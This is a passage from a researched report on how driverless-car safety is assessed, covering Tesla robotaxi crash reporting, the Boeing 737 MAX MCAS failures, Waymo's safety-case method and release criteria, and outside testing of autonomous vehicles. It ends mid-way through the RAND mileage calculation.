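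The claim of no injuries is harder to accept as it stands. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report to NHTSA about a driverless Tesla in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard. One rider said they had sought medical care, and the report lists the severity as minor with hospitalisation. Tesla may not count a pothole as a crash, or an allegation as an injury. The case shows that the zero depends on Tesla's definitions, though one minor injury would barely change the comparison with 9.1.

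The reported severity of a crash can also change later. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then amended the report five months later to say that someone had needed hospital treatment, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*. That crash isn't counted in the record for the 3.11 million miles because a monitor was aboard. Leaving monitored miles out of a driverless record makes sense because the monitor may have prevented crashes, but it also leaves out crashes that happened despite the monitor, which are still evidence about the software.

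Until May 2026 Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold its accounts of each taxi crash. Once public, the accounts showed that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Anyone relying on the redacted reports would have blamed the software for both. Other accounts described taxis clipping the mirrors of other vehicles and one hitting a dog.

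Tesla has continued to withhold accounts of crashes elsewhere. Four Cybercabs crashed in September 2026 with a test driver aboard, one of them at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries, and one person went to hospital. Tesla reported all four as driver-assistance crashes, so they don't count towards its driverless record, and marked its accounts of them as confidential. The other drivers may have been at fault. But the crashes include the best public evidence of how the Cybercab behaves at highway speed, and only Tesla and NHTSA have the accounts needed to interpret it.

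On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether this figure included supervised driving. Either the driverless total had more than tripled in about six weeks, or Tesla was now counting miles that it leaves out of its safety report.

### The Cybercab

Tesla began public rides in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. In a Model Y, a monitor could stop the car, and someone in the driver's seat could steer it. Nobody inside a Cybercab can steer, so only a remote operator might be able to correct the software's mistakes.

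NHTSA opened an audit the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla had itself certified that the Cybercab met every applicable federal standard. One of these standards requires a foot control for the brakes, which the Cybercab does not have. The audit is examining, among other things, how far Tesla's certification relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

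Tesla could have asked for an exemption, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did for its own car without manual controls. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told IBTimes Australia that he could see no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies with the standards (*NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*). Tesla can reply that pedals and mirrors serve no purpose in a car without a driver, and NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards. But the agency says the existing ones stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* notes that an audit is not a finding of fault.

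The standards in dispute cover equipment such as brake pedals, mirrors and indicators. Tesla could satisfy all of them without showing that its software can recognise a closed freeway or detect when glare has blinded a camera.

In mid-September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 questions under oath by the end of the month, with penalties of up to $139 million, according to *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (Primary Ignition, 2026). Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that the public version of its answers contains no information. By early December the Cybercab was also carrying passengers in Dallas, and Tesla had announced that it would start in Miami on 12 December.

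## Boeing's 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: flight software whose authority its reviewers did not grasp

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board, after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional code, not AI, and Boeing's engineers could have read every line. But several of the people who approved it misunderstood what it could do, and the pilots in the first crash did not know it existed. The case suggests that being able to read the neural network in a system like Tesla's would not ensure that the people approving it understood what it could do.

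### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing was under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one high-speed test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires a smooth force on the column.

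Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it added MCAS. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this automatically when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS would lower the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

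### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. It acted only if the angle of attack was high and the plane was turning hard enough to produce a certain G-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

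A plane can approach a stall at low speed without any unusual G-force, so MCAS could no longer require one to activate. Dropping that requirement removed a safeguard, because a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have met it by itself.

The pilots' reaction time also became more important. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. The original limit would have stopped it at 0.6 degrees, after little more than two seconds, but the new limit allowed it to move for about nine seconds, to more than twice the 1.1 degrees Boeing had assumed.

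The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS then reset and, if the sensor still read high, acted again five seconds after they released the switches. If a pilot undid 2 degrees of every 2.5, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds and 5 degrees after ten. Pulling the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser, but these cannot hold the nose up once the stabiliser has tilted too far.

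### The Lion Air flight

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air's mechanics fitted a replacement left sensor to one of its MAXs in Bali. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but left important details out of the maintenance log. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), links this omission to the failure to repair the fault.

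The plane took off from Jakarta as flight 610 at about 6.20 the next morning. As its nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall. The captain's speed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's. The false sensor reading caused both problems, but nothing in the cockpit indicated this.

MCAS began to lower the nose when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain trimmed it back up, and the crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for a time. When they retracted the flaps once more, MCAS resumed, and the captain countered it for about six minutes. MCAS activated more than 20 times during the flight. The captain handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, so the stabiliser moved further out of position each time. Soon neither pilot could hold the nose up, and the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing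 all 189 people on board.

The crew on the previous flight survived the same fault, which suggests that better flying or maintenance could have prevented the crash, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises their view that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots of flight 610 how to respond quickly to such a malfunction (Euronews, 2019).

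### What differed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the false readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information. By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, airlines therefore knew that MCAS existed and that cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor would stop it.

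Soon after take-off, the left sensor failed and showed an angle of about 75 degrees, which was impossible in that climb. MCAS lowered the nose once the flaps were retracted. Unlike the Lion Air pilots, this crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was already well out of position. This also disabled the electric trim that could have moved it back, so the pilots had only the hand wheel.

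The force needed to turn that wheel increases with the plane's speed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position. The engines were still at take-off power, and the pilots could not move the wheel enough. They apparently restored the electric power so that they could use the trim switches again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

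The pilots could have reduced the power, or trimmed the nose up further before using the cut-off switches. But Boeing would also have had difficulty discovering how hard this recovery was. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its hand wheel did not reproduce the forces in the real plane.

### How the approval failed

Christopher Hart, the former NTSB chairman, led the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. The team traced the four-second assumption to FAA guidance for test flights, in which the pilot knows which failure is coming. The guidance allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The team found no studies to support these figures, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer,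 even with events they expected.

Boeing had its own reason to doubt the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 onwards but did not tell the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. In the same documents, Boeing wrote that a typical response took about four seconds. The assumption may have been reasonable for an average pilot in a test, but an airliner must also be safe when its crew responds slowly.

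Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct the stabiliser after each activation, so it concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think this was a safety issue.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed the simpler failure behind both crashes, a false reading from one sensor.

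Boeing did not fully reassess the software's enlarged authority either. Its safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to update the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. The assessment therefore covered an earlier version than the one certified, much as Waymo's older miles provided little evidence about its August 2025 release.

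Some Boeing staff misunderstood the design. In December 2015, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether one faulty sensor could affect MCAS. Six months later, an adviser asked a similar question, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Someone could have answered these questions by checking the code.

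#### What Boeing told the FAA and pilots

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to "speed trim", an existing function that also moved the stabiliser.

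Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS. But the information was scattered across documents and went to separate groups. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

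On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did. The FAA board that assessed pilot training therefore also lacked full information about MCAS.

FAA rules for updated models added to the problem by focusing review on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had kept the angle-of-attack sensors from the previous 737, so the sensors fell outside this review, even though a false reading could now cause the flight software to move the tail.

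#### Review by the manufacturer

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had initially kept control of two safety documents that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017, it rejected the latest version of the other because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane on 8 March.

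Boeing's unit for delegated certification work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that most aviation authorities delegate work, which can be safe with enough oversight. But it also says that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

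That judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible, because several of the dangerous features were easy to criticise once someone saw them together. The House report is harsher on Boeing and the FAA. Democratic staff wrote it, so its account of motives deserves some caution, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails, and its account of how the approval failed broadly matches the technical review's.

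### Two sensors, one activation and a limit

In its review of the plane's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. Boeing changed both and limited how far MCAS could push the nose down. The FAA also set up an independent board of specialists to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The agency let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

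| Feature | Boeing's KC-46 military tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | One | Repeated | One in response to a false reading |
| Power to lower the nose | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited so that pilots can overcome it |
| Effect of pulling back the column | Turns MCAS off | Does not turn MCAS off | Can override MCAS |

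Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for the tanker, with similar protections. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new on the MAX, partly because the tanker had it, although the two versions differed in the features that mattered most.

MCAS shows that people can read a system's code without understanding how the system will behave in use. An engineer could learn from the code that a high sensor reading would move the stabiliser, and that this could happen again, but not how often a sensor would fail, what a pilot would do with several alarms sounding, or how hard the hand wheel would be to turn at high speed. Boeing needed to study the software, plane and crew together. The same would be true of a driving network, even if people could read it perfectly.

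The redesign protects passengers even if engineers have missed something. For example, if both sensors gave the same false reading, MCAS could still wrongly push the nose down, but only once and by an amount the pilots could overcome. Limiting MCAS has little downside, because the plane can fly without it. In a brief simulator session with MCAS off, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found nothing unsafe in high-speed turns.

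Software that does all the driving is harder to limit, because a driverless car cannot turn it off and keep driving, although engineers have put guards around some learned controllers. Any such limit also needs protection from later changes. Boeing more than quadrupled its original limit of 0.6 degrees without updating the safety assessment.

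## How Waymo decides that software may drive without a human

Boeing assessed the safety of an earlier version of its MCAS software than the one it put into service. Waymo has many more chances to make this mistake, because it keeps changing its driving software. According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo reviews the system again before each safety-relevant update, each expansion into a new area and each new type of vehicle. Waymo itself decides whether to go ahead, and it uses a safety case to explain why anyone should trust those decisions.

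### A small safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A developer makes a claim, which must be either true or false, and supports it with evidence such as test results. The developer also gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Nobody can test a claim as broad as "the car is safe", so the developer divides it into narrower ones.

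A developer might claim that at night, on lit streets with a 30 mph limit, its car will stop before reaching a pedestrian standing in its lane in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.

| Sub-claim | Invented evidence |
|---|---|
| The software detects the pedestrian from at least 30 metres away | 10,000 recorded night-time encounters, with three late detections |
| It starts braking within half a second | 5,000 simulated encounters, with no late braking |
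| The car then stops within 18 metres, even on a wet road | 200 stops from 30 mph on a test track |
| The car stays off these streets when the lamps are out | 50 trials with the lamps switched off |

A car at 30 mph travels just under 7 metres in half a second, so it stops within 25 metres of detecting the pedestrian, with 5 metres to spare.

A reviewer then asks how the developer found the 10,000 encounters. An engineer had searched the fleet's logs for everything the software had labelled as a pedestrian. This excluded anyone the software never recognised, so the result shows only that the software recognises people early if it recognises them at all. Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so this kind of search would have missed her.

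Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a "defeater". Another million recordings collected in the same way would not remove it. The developer would need people to look for pedestrians in the raw footage, without help from the software, and then count the failures again.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo's safety case lists each argument and its evidence alongside a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments. Waymo added these two columns in response to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The counter-arguments column records alternatives and why Waymo rejected them. Doubts that the company cannot yet answer presumably go under limitations, so a regulator should read that column first.

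### What "absence of unreasonable risk" means

Waymo's case has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the main industry standards define safety. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". European and UN rules use the same idea and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

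The definition doesn't specify how much risk society accepts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists some ways to decide that the standard ISO 21448 allows. Under one, the system must reduce risk compared with a benchmark, such as human drivers. Under another, the company must keep reducing risk for as long as further measures are practicable. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers would pass the first test, but it could fail the second if its maker had ignored a practicable precaution, such as routing cars away from school buses.

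Waymo divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service hazards come from everything else involved in running a taxi service, including remote assistance. A remote assistant's mistake in telling a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals belongs in this last layer, although the resulting danger was in how the car drove. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the layers overlap.

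For each hazard, engineers trace the steps that could lead to harm: a condition triggers a dangerous behaviour, somebody is exposed to it, and nobody brings the situation under control in time. Waymo can intervene at any of these steps. For example, if parked vans may hide pedestrians, Waymo can move a sensor, make the car slow down beside vans, or keep the car off the street.

### The twelve criteria

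*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), published by Waymo, lists the twelve criteria the company uses to review a release. They fall roughly into three groups.

| Purpose | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Finding hazards and checking the design | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation |
| Predicting how the car will drive | Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, rules of the road, vulnerable road users, high-severity situations |
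| Dealing with known faults and surprises | Conservative severity estimates, risk management, field safety |

The first group is largely about whether engineers have finished their work. The engineers list what could go wrong, write requirements to prevent it, and test whether the system meets each one. If the system fails a requirement, Waymo assesses the resulting risk and tracks it if it is more than "very low", but the failure does not automatically stop a release.

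The second group contains most of the evidence about driving. "Impeded progress" covers cars that stop where they shouldn't or that staff have to retrieve, as happened in San Francisco's power cut. For the rules of the road, engineers turn traffic laws into testable requirements and measure how often the car meets them. Stopping for a school bus would be one such requirement. The criterion for vulnerable road users combines what all the other tests found about pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so that poor results around pedestrians are visible even when results around cars are good.

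In the third group, engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it has caused none. If a car clips a traffic cone, they would presumably ask what would have happened to a road worker standing there. Field safety covers monitoring after release and includes the power to suspend part or all of the service.

Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one score, which is reasonable because nobody knows how to add a cybersecurity weakness to a rate of late braking. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single bad result seldom blocks a release, although individual events have done so. Two careful people could therefore read the same twelve reports and reach different decisions.

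### Who approves a release

Each testing method has an owner at Waymo, who proposes targets and reports the results for each release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The board also approves the targets. Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a poor result.

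The board decides whether and how to release software. It can exclude dense fog from the operating conditions, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain. It can also release the software to a few cars first. Suppose a release contains a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles. If the first cars drive 200,000 miles, Waymo has about an 86 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − e⁻²). For a fault that appears once in a million miles, the chance is only 18 per cent (1 − e⁻⁰·²). If the software then went to a whole fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2025, that fault would appear about twice a week.

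The reviewers rely partly on data from earlier releases that they consider still relevant, because a new release has few miles of its own. But to decide that the old data still apply, they must predict what the new software has changed. The August 2025 release, after which cars began passing stopped school buses, shows how that prediction can fail.

### Testing against an attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the twelve methods in detail. The method tests how the car responds when somebody else creates a sudden danger, for example by running a red light.

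To build a library of such situations, engineers combine types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres, road layouts and traffic signals. They discard combinations that cannot lead to a collision, such as two vehicles that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. They then add complications, including low sun, steep hills and hidden pedestrians. They check the library against police crash records, studies that filmed ordinary drivers, dashcam recordings and Waymo's own logs. Waymo researchers also compared the library with their reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona.

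Most tests start on a closed track. Staff drive real vehicles, or use mannequins where people would be in danger, while a Waymo car records what its sensors detect. Engineers can then alter the recording so that another vehicle arrives sooner or passes closer than would have been safe on the track. They can do the same with recordings of hazardous events on public roads. If a situation is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as an encounter with a tram, they generate the sensor data artificially. Waymo then runs each new software release through the whole set of tests in simulation, which takes several weeks.

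Waymo compares the results with those of a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. The company fitted this driver's reaction times to data on real people who had their eyes on the road. The simulated driver reacts faster when a danger develops more suddenly. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, an advantage no real driver has. It also gives the simulated driver faster reactions in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the test harder for the software.

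In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the imaginary driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the road user who had to respond. This suggests that the benchmark is demanding, but the figure does not measure the performance of Waymo's software.

In each group of similar conflicts, the software must have no more collisions than the imaginary driver, and no more that are likely to cause serious injury. Waymo counts a collision with a pedestrian as likely to cause serious injury if the estimated chance is at least 10 per cent for an adult or 1.5 per cent for a child.

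Conflicts are judged in separate groups because a combined total can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose the software avoids 95 of 100 conflicts with vehicles and 80 of 100 with pedestrians, while the imaginary driver avoids 90 and 85. Both avoid 175 in total, but the software fails with pedestrians because it avoids fewer of those conflicts than the driver does. A group's total can likewise hide worse performance on part of the group, as happened with the retrained detector that got worse at recognising wheelchair users.

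Waymo also concentrates on situations that separate good drivers from slightly slower ones. It varies the imaginary driver's reaction time and adds situations to any group in which the slower version does not perform measurably worse. This is a sensible way to compare two drivers, but it gives less attention to situations that any attentive person would handle easily. A learned component may fail in these easy situations, for example by not recognising a person in an unusual costume on an empty street. Kusano and colleagues rely on Waymo's other methods to find such failures.

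One of these methods replays long stretches of ordinary recorded driving with the new software in control. Another uses test cars with a trained specialist at the wheel. When the specialist takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the software had kept driving. It combines the collisions in these simulations with real ones to predict how many collisions of each severity the fleet will have per million miles, then compares the prediction with human drivers' collision rates. The NTSB's published record contains no comparable evidence from Uber before the Tempe crash.

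Such predictions depend on assumptions about other people. For example, a cyclist in the recording may have moved aside because the car slowed down. If the new software does not slow down, the recorded cyclist will still move aside, and the simulation may miss a collision. To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how the cyclist would have reacted, which can also be wrong.

### How Waymo checks the simulator

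To check its simulator, Waymo runs the same software through the same situation in simulation and on a test track, then compares the outcomes. If the real car stops short of a mannequin and the simulated car hits it, something in the simulation is wrong. Kusano and colleagues stress that the simulated sensors must also be realistic. A simulator that gives the planning software a perfect list of objects would hide every perception error.

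Small errors in the simulator matter here because Waymo chooses situations in which a slightly slower reaction changes the result. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, which may be the difference between a near miss and a collision. So it is useful to know whether the errors lean in one direction. They will partly cancel out over many tests if the simulator makes the car stop slightly too early as often as slightly too late, but not if it always makes the brakes a little too good.

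The check is weakest for situations that Waymo simulates because they are too dangerous or impractical to stage on a track. Engineers can partly test the simulation by recreating a safe real scene and checking whether the software reacts as it did to the original. They still have to assume that the simulated sensors remain accurate at higher speeds or around unfamiliar objects.

### The standards behind the method

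Several standards shape this work, but companies and regulators have yet to agree on minimum targets.

The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers using it rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether those involved could react in time to prevent harm. The last is harder to rate when the car has no driver.

ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by an inadequate design or specification rather than by a malfunction, such as Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that under this standard, a developer must also argue that scenarios nobody has identified will not create too much risk. A company can't test an unknown scenario, but it can track how often new kinds appear. If 10,000 conflicts include 20 kinds that each occurred exactly once, a standard statistical estimate of the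 chance that the next conflict will be of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000. Waymo tracks how quickly it discovers new situations that could cause severe injuries, though a low rate in Phoenix may not hold in a city with snow.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on learned components, including their data and their performance over time. It assumes that the company has already set requirements for the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues complain that it does not explain how to turn those into requirements for a trained model.

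ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. A draft that Favarò and colleagues quoted in 2023 called for explicit limits on risk for each known source of harm. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, sets out the topics a safety case must cover but lets the company choose how to structure the argument.

### Is good behaviour enough?

Waymo designed its twelve criteria to work for any kind of driving software. None is specifically about training data, although the first covers weaknesses in individual components. This approach is close to the view that a company need only specify how a car should behave and test whether it does, whatever software it runs.

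There are good reasons to judge driving software by how it behaves. Whether a pedestrian is injured depends on what the car does, however its software is written. The code of Boeing's MCAS flight software was readable, but people still misunderstood how the plane would behave. Tests of behaviour also work for an end-to-end system that has no separate parts to inspect, and a company can repeat them after every update.

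The opposing view is that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety for a learned component. Nolte and colleagues report Koopman's argument that careful engineering gives people a strong reason to expect, before testing begins, that a system will be safe, and that machine learning weakens this expectation. For example, if a test finds a serious hidden fault 80 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower the chance of such a fault from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the chance was 30 per cent before the test, the same result would lower it only to about 8 per cent.

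Evidence about the training data can change that starting estimate. If a developer can show that the data include many pedestrians in rain, in wheelchairs and partly hidden by vans, there is more reason to expect the software to perform well in situations that fall between the ones tested. The developer must also show how errors in a component affect the whole car. For example, a detector that misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of camera images may be almost harmless or very dangerous, depending on how the misses are distributed. If they are independent, the detector will almost never miss the same person in ten images in a row (a probability of 0.01¹⁰). If they all involve the same few people, it may miss 1 pedestrian in 100 in every image.

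Nolte and colleagues start from behaviour but do not claim that testing it is enough. In their example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars, engineers first decide that the car must allow for people it cannot see. From this they derive a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues call the approach a "starting point" and accept that learned components bring their own risks.

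This seems the better position. Safety has to be judged by the car's behaviour, because good training data don't make a car safe if it still hits people. But no company can test every situation, and evidence about the data helps it choose which ones to test. For example, an engineer who knows that the training set contains only 30 people with umbrellas can stage tests with umbrellas on the track next.

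### Cars that take instructions

Specifying behaviour is even harder for cars that respond to spoken or written requests. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which one model combines camera images and language to choose driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

The hazard analysis used with ISO 26262 normally lists only dangerous events. The researchers added safe ones, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. They considered nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and used them to build two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts suitable ones. They then used both arguments to write part of a safety case for SimLingo, which drives with a camera in the CARLA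 simulator.

The study shows how to organise such a case, but not that SimLingo is safe. Its procedure takes evidence from a system's existing documents, so the case depends on tests that others have already run. The nine situations cover only a small part of what passengers might ask, and "Follow that ambulance" could involve several at once. The researchers leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for future work.

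### What outsiders can check

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* says safety cases can give regulators an "unprecedented line of sight" into a company's decisions, which they could if regulators saw the whole case. Waymo has published its method and criteria, but the 2025 paper leaves out the targets, and Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account "a methods paper, not a results paper". Readers can judge whether the method makes sense and look for hazards it omits, but they can't tell whether a particular release passed easily, barely passed, or missed a target that the board decided to overlook.

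The people who write Waymo's safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but everyone involved works inside the company. In the case, Waymo argues mainly that its process will produce safe releases if staff follow it properly. A regulator who accepted that argument would still need the results for the release now on the road.

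Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the University of Ottawa, propose that outsiders check safety cases for AI. They studied how developers write these cases for AI in general and found that traditional cases assume a stable design with known failure modes, while developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Under their proposal, developers would update the case as they test and change the system. Government bodies or accredited firms would check that the evidence was genuine and complete. A registry would keep each approved version, which would make it harder to repeat Boeing's mistake.

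The researchers illustrated their method with software that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, so they have not shown that the method would work for a fleet of cars. An outside reviewer would also need enough expertise to find a defeater like the one in the pedestrian example. The table in that example would look complete to anyone who did not ask how the developer had collected its recordings.

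Outsiders could also test the car without seeing the company's code or trusting its simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) sets out 783 such test cases for 14 driving skills, developed for the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe. For most skills, the researchers graded difficulty by how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate, or how quickly it would have to change lanes. They left out trivial and impossible cases.

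Such an examination would catch a badly flawed system but could easily miss a rarer fault. Only 83 of the cases involve pedestrians or other vulnerable road users crossing the road. Software that failed in 2 per cent of such crossings would still pass all 83 about 19 per cent of the time (0.98⁸³ ≈ 0.19). Companies could also train their software to pass any cases they knew in advance, so an examiner would need to keep some of the cases secret and change them regularly.

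A regulator could learn more by asking Waymo to submit its targets and predicted collision rates before each release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already describes monitoring that shows whether the cars meet the measures Waymo used to approve them. With Waymo's targets and predictions, the regulator could make the same comparison without understanding the software. After several releases, it would know how far to trust the predictions, at least for collisions frequent enough to measure.

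## Waymo's crash record: what millions of driverless miles can show

Before each release, Waymo predicts how often its cars will crash. The cars have now driven enough miles without a driver that anyone can compare their actual crashes with those of human drivers, and they have much lower rates of most kinds of crash. The evidence about deaths is still limited.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars. RAND, an American research organisation, published a calculation that year of how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, first considered a fleet that drives n miles without a death. If the fleet's true rate were r deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the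 developer needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

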